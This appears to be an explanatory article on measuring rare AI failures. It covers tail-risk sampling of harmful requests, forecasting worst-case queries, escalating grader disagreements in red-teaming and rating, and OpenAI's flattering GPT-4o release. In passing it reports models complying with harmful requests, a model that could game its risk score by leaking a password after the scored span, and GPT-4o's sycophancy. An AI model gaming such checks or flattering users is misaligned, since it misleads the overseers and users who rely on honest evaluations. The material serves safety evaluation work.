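A developer can use the standard Good–Turing estimate to judge how likely the next output is to show a new kind of failure. The estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of outputs. If three kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 outputs, the chance that the next output shows a new kind is about 0.3%. Deleting one-off failures as outliers would reduce this estimate to zero. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper limits on this chance, which a developer can check at any point during testing.

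### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most tests sample one answer per question, so they can miss a model that refuses a request 999 times and complies once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and complied at least once with 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. It complied with fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when both were sampled only a few times, but with more after 1,000 samples per request.

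Counting a request as a failure if any of its 10,000 answers is judged harmful takes the maximum score, which makes the result very sensitive to false alarms. If the AI judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if the model never complied. False alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's result, because Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9% with the same judge. But the judge might make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

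Sampling 10,000 answers takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the alteration made 200 times as likely therefore counts as 1/200 of an answer. This method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

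### Forecasting rare failures from the highest scores

Even a large test is small compared with real use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the highest scores in a small test to estimate how dangerous the worst query in a large deployment will be. They score each query by its elicitation probability, the probability p that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour, so they don't need to see an actual failure.

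1. Measure p for each test query and convert it to ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest values of ψ. For each one, estimate the share S of queries that score at least as high. For the highest of 1,000 queries, S is about 1/1,000.
3. Fit the straight line log S = aψ + b to these ten points.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert ψ back to a probability.

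The line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, log S is close to a straight line far enough into the tail.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million (10^−6), and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the harmful behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test exceeded about 0.01%.

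Jones and colleagues tested the method, which is based on the ten highest scores, on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50, which is large, but these probabilities span many powers of ten. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores was typically wrong by a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the ten-score method. The bell curve depends mostly on the many ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the worst ones.

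Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes less compute than checking whether whole answers are harmful. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, the method's predictions of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

### Why clipping would ruin the forecast

The forecast depends on the ten highest scores, which an outlier rule would remove. In the example with 1,000 queries, repeated three-sigma clipping of the probabilities would delete all ten. If the developer then fitted the line to the next ten, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to about 1 in 60,000, roughly 1,000 times too low. Capping the ten highest scores at the eleventh would be no better, because all ten points would have the same ψ and there would be no slope to extrapolate.

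A false high score can also distort a line fitted to only ten points, so it makes sense to verify those ten cases first.

Even with correct scores, the forecast can be badly wrong. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all 11 models they tested. One possible cause is that the scores curve upward beyond the tested range, so a straight-line forecast falls below them.

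A test may also contain no examples of a rare, dangerous kind of query. Suppose one medical question in 5,000 uses an unusual unit of measurement that leads the model to give wrong doses. A test of 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of including none of these, and the other questions may not reveal the problem. A deployment of 100,000 questions would include about 20.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model so that its worst scores follow the line. In a game where users tried to extract a secret password, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. They warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password after the part of its reply that the score covers. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger version of the model. The password appeared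 in 388 replies before training and in none afterwards.

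## Sending extreme scores for a second look

Tail summaries and forecasts depend on a few extreme scores, so a developer needs to find out which of those scores are right. Rules for combining scores can't do this, because the five scores can be the same whether the answer is dangerous or a grader was careless. Escalation means having someone examine the output again before settling its score. The developer must choose what triggers the second look, who does it, what that person sees and how to set the final score.

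### Third readers in exam marking

Exam boards often have two people mark each essay and call in a third if the marks differ too much. *A Study of Raters' Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance* (Ahmadi, 2019) describes three ways to set the final mark. The table applies them to an AI answer that two graders scored 1 and 9 for harm.

| Method | Final score | If the third score is 8 | If the third score is 2 |
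|---|---|---|---|
| Tertium quid | Average of the third score and the closer of the first two | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Expert judgment | The third score alone | 8 | 2 |
| Parity | Average of all three | 6 | 4 |

With the invented cut-offs used earlier, if the third score is 8, the developer trains the model to avoid such answers under every method. If the third score is 2, the developer discards the answer under expert judgment and parity, but uses it as a good training example under tertium quid, because that method drops the 9.

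Tertium quid can also make graders look more consistent than they are. If three people picked scores between 0 and 10 at random, any two would differ by 3.3 points on average, but the third would differ from the closer of the other two by only 2.1. In *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, Johnson and colleagues (2000) compared four methods that testing agencies use and found that some may inflate reliability, and that the choice of method may change how many papers pass.

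Graders can also settle a difference by discussing it, as the Rwandan doctors did. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two researchers rated 4,134 AI responses and discussed every gap of two or more points. They could agree on a score that neither had given at first, and they recorded a reason for each agreed score. Ahmadi's review of research on discussion found mixed results. In one study, scores from discussion matched experts' scores better than averaged scores did, while another concluded that discussion works better for training graders than for settling scores.

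A third reading may add little if too many disagreements trigger it. Hill (2001), in *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, used data from Pennsylvania, where two teams of three people had scored the same essays. When any disagreement on any of five criteria brought in the third scorer, 79% of the essays needed a third reading, but the share that one team passed and the other failed fell only from 14.0% to 13.3%.

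Hill then tried rereading only when a student's total over three essays was just below the pass mark. This meant rereading 7% of the essays and worked about as well as rules that required rereading two to four times as many. The teams still disagreed on 8% of students, compared with 9% without rereading. Hill measured whether two teams agreed, so the study can't show how often a third reader catches something the others missed. It does suggest rereading essays when a new score could change the decision.

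### Arbitration in STAR

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) adapted the third reader to red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Its 225 red teamers produced 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-step scale for whether the chatbot had broken a particular rule, and wrote their reasons. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then added a rating and an explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings.

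The annotators and arbitrators were chosen for their knowledge. Medical professionals rated medical conversations, and members of a demographic group rated conversations in which the red teamer had targeted that group. Members of the targeted group judged the hate speech rule broken in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. Suvarna and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their data, so a developer can't assume that the people affected will grade more strictly.

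Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators typically weighed both annotators' arguments instead of just picking a side. The written reasons also showed where the instructions were unclear, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes breaks the rule. The researchers had no answer key, so they couldn't establish whether arbitration made the ratings more accurate.

The trigger also misses some important disagreements. If one annotator thinks the chatbot probably broke the rule and the other thinks it probably didn't, their scores are only one step apart, so no arbitrator reads the conversation. A developer could catch these cases by also sending a conversation to an arbitrator whenever its two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

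Any trigger based on disagreement will miss errors that graders share. *When raters disagree, then what* examined marks from a 1997 session of a spoken English test and found that such triggers often miss other unusual ratings too. It recommends also looking for sets of marks that don't fit a statistical model of the raters.

A third reader can't settle a dispute about what a rule means, either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, the Thai examiners agreed that one answer's conclusions were correct but disagreed about its mark, because the candidate hadn't cited a decisive section of the law. The marking regulation allowed them to treat that omission either as ruining the reasoning or as a smaller fault. Another examiner could only have sided with one of the two readings, so the exam board would have to clarify the regulation.

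### What the second reader should see

The second reader shouldn't see the first scores. Suppose a reader who works independently recognises 80% of hidden dangers. If seeing four low scores leads that reader to pass half of the answers without a proper check, the reader will recognise only 40%. Seeing the 9 could instead lead the reader to confirm a false alarm.

Texas hides the computer's score from the people who check its automated exam marking. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a computer program scored 9.69 million written answers, then people rescored 28.2% of them, and the human score was final. The agency sent people the answers that the program flagged as unusual or scored with the least confidence, as well as a random sample of about 10%.

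In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled annotators' disagreements about patients' records while looking at both answers. Seeing both answers makes it easier to check the annotators' evidence, but the third answer is no longer independent. If only one annotator gave an answer, the haematologist still checked it instead of accepting it by default.

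The reader does need to know what the concern was. Someone asked only to rate the harm of the fever-medicine answer may overlook the dose, as the first four graders did. Asking "Is this dose right for a two-year-old?" directs the reader to the dose but also suggests that something is wrong, so the developer should ask the same question about some unflagged answers.

### Checking one rule at a time

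AI judges can also miss a problem when they have too much to check at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges assess 500 conversations against 57 rules, simplified from the ones OpenAI publishes for its models. The judges checked the rules both one at a time and all at once.

In one conversation, a user asked whether it was safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The AI replied that it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Liao and colleagues note in a December 2026 blog post that the AI didn't encourage the user to contact a medical professional. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked the full set of rules.

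Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant difference between the two settings, and almost all the shifts were towards leniency in the full set. Making the judge give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict reduced contradictions for three judges but increased them for two. Training one judge to match its separate verdicts reduced its contradictions from 70.9% of conversations to 37.5%.

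Contradictions also became more common as the set of rules grew, from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of this increase would happen even without leniency. If a judge flagged each rule at random 2% of the time in both settings, its overall verdicts would conflict for about 8% of conversations with two rules and 43% with 57. But random flags wouldn't push nearly all the rules in the same direction.

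Liao and colleagues had no verdicts known to be correct to compare with, so the separate checks may sometimes have been too strict. Many of the large shifts involved rules about style, such as being concise. However, they cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which separate checks gave better results than combined ones.

Running all 57 checks separately would flag 68% of harmless outputs at least once if each check had a 2% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent. A second look avoids most of these false alarms by checking only the rule that a grader thought the output had broken.

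### Passing uncertain cases to stronger judges

AI judges can do some of the second looks. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for choosing the better of two answers in which a cheap judge passes uncertain cases to a stronger one.

1. Prompt the judge several times, each time with a different set of examples of people's preferences.
2. Average the judge's probabilities over these prompts. The answer with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the judge's confidence.
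3. Take a few hundred comparisons that people have already labelled, and start with a very high confidence threshold. Lower it in steps, each time calculating an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people above the threshold. Use the last threshold before this limit exceeds the target.
4. Accept verdicts above the threshold and send the rest to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, leave the case undecided.

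The upper limit in step 3 allows for luck. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, and 200 labelled comparisons are above the threshold. If the judge is wrong on 12 of them (6%), the limit at 90% confidence is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. With 15 wrong (7.5%), the limit is about 10.5%, so the threshold fails.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on chatbot answers with a target of 85% agreement. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data and decided 63% of the comparisons. GPT-4-turbo, the strongest of the three judges, made only 17.5% of those decisions. Using GPT-4-turbo alone and taking its confidence at face value met the target in 0.1% of the splits. In a separate check, people agreed with one another less on undecided cases than on decided ones, so the method tended to set aside cases that people find hard.

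The guarantee covers average agreement with people, which is weak protection against rare harm. If the method were adapted to yes-or-no harm verdicts and 1% of outputs were harmful, a judge that confidently passed everything could meet a 95% agreement target without escalating any outputs.

A developer could instead set the threshold using only harmful outputs. To be 90% confident that the judge wrongly passes no more than 10% of them, the developer needs at least 22 harmful examples, and the judge must pass none of them. Experts would have to read about 2,200 randomly sampled outputs to find 22 harmful ones.

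### How many outputs go to review

The earlier example had 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 were harmful in a way that is hard to see. Each of five independent graders flagged 30% of the harmful outputs and 2% of the harmless ones. The table compares sending an output to review after one flag with waiting for two, assuming that the reviewer recognises 80% of the harmful outputs and wrongly rejects 2% of the harmless ones.

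| | One flag | Two flags |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs sent to review | 10,344 | 852 |
| Harmful outputs among them | 832 | 472 |
| Harmless outputs among them | 9,512 | 380 |
| Harmful outputs the reviewer confirms | 666 | 377 |
| Harmless outputs the reviewer rejects | 190 | 8 |
| Harmful outputs still missed | 334 | 623 |

At three minutes per review, the one-flag trigger requires about 517 hours of reviewing and the two-flag trigger requires 43. With the extra 474 hours, reviewers catch 289 more harmful outputs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does, as in the earlier break-even calculation. For dangers that are easy to see, the one-flag trigger only adds needless work.

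The reviewer's skill matters as much as the trigger. A reviewer who is no better than the original graders would confirm only 250 of the 832 harmful outputs that the one-flag trigger sends for review. A pharmacist with a dosing table could confirm far more of the dosing errors.

A cheap AI judge could reduce the number of outputs people read by first checking each one for the specific problem. Suppose it sends people 90% of the harmful outputs that the one-flag trigger selects, but only 20% of the harmless ones. People would then read 2,651 outputs instead of 10,344, including 749 of the 832 harmful ones. This works only if the judge doesn't miss the same problems as the first graders.

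When graders make the same errors, the number of outputs to review also changes. If all five graders always gave the same verdict, both triggers would send 2,280 outputs to review, of which only 300 would be harmful. A developer should therefore run a trial before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

### Random checks of what the rule leaves out

Under the two-flag trigger, nobody reads the 9,492 outputs with a lone flag, so the developer doesn't know that 360 of them are harmful. To estimate the number, the developer can keep the discarded scores and review a random sample of those outputs. In a sample of 500, a perfectly accurate reader would find about 19 harmful outputs. Scaling up gives an estimate of about 360 lost warnings, with a standard error of about 80. The developer can compare that loss with the cost of reviewing every lone flag.

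Unflagged outputs need checks too, because they include the harmful ones that every grader missed. In this example, 168 of the 89,656 unflagged outputs are harmful, or 0.19%. A sample of 500 has a 39% chance of containing none of them, and finding 19 would take about 10,000 readings. The developer can search more efficiently by checking extra outputs on topics where a mistake is likely to be serious, such as doses for children, as long as they allow for this when estimating the overall rate.

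Complaints can reveal some of these misses without sampling. In Texas, parents can ask to have a person rescore an answer, and the state waives the fee if the score changes, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). But people complain only about problems they notice, so a parent who trusts a wrong dose has no reason to complain.

Checks can also show that a trigger is unnecessary. The Texas Education Agency found that people nearly always agreed with the program's scores for answers with unfamiliar vocabulary, so it may stop sending those answers to people.

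Reviewers shouldn't know which outputs are random checks. Under the one-flag trigger, 92% of the outputs they see are harmless, so they may get into the habit of passing everything. The developer can test for this by including some outputs whose correct rating is already known. Exam boards do the same with answers that experts have already scored, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*. They use the results to decide whether to retrain a marker, rescore their work or dismiss them.

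### The warning about GPT-4o

OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite some testers' unease, because the average results were good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The company believes the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. It had already discussed the risk of flattery, but none of its release tests measured how much the model flattered users.

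OpenAI considered holding back the update because of the testers' impressions, but gave more weight to the favourable user trial. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version the next day. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

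OpenAI later said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. A second look would have been a smaller step than cancelling the release. The company could have asked the testers which replies felt off, turned their answers into specific questions, such as whether the model praises a bad plan, and compared the old and new models on those questions.

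The good results were weak evidence against the testers' concern. If a test doesn't measure flattery, a flattering model can score as well as an honest one. Users may even prefer the flattery, and then a favourable trial is no reassurance.

However, we can't learn much from this case about how often a developer should act on such unease. The testers were judging a whole model, and their warning was so vague that a second look might not have found the problem in time. The case is also well known because the release went wrong. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so we can't estimate their false-alarm rate. The company could estimate it by recording each warning before a release and checking later whether it was justified.
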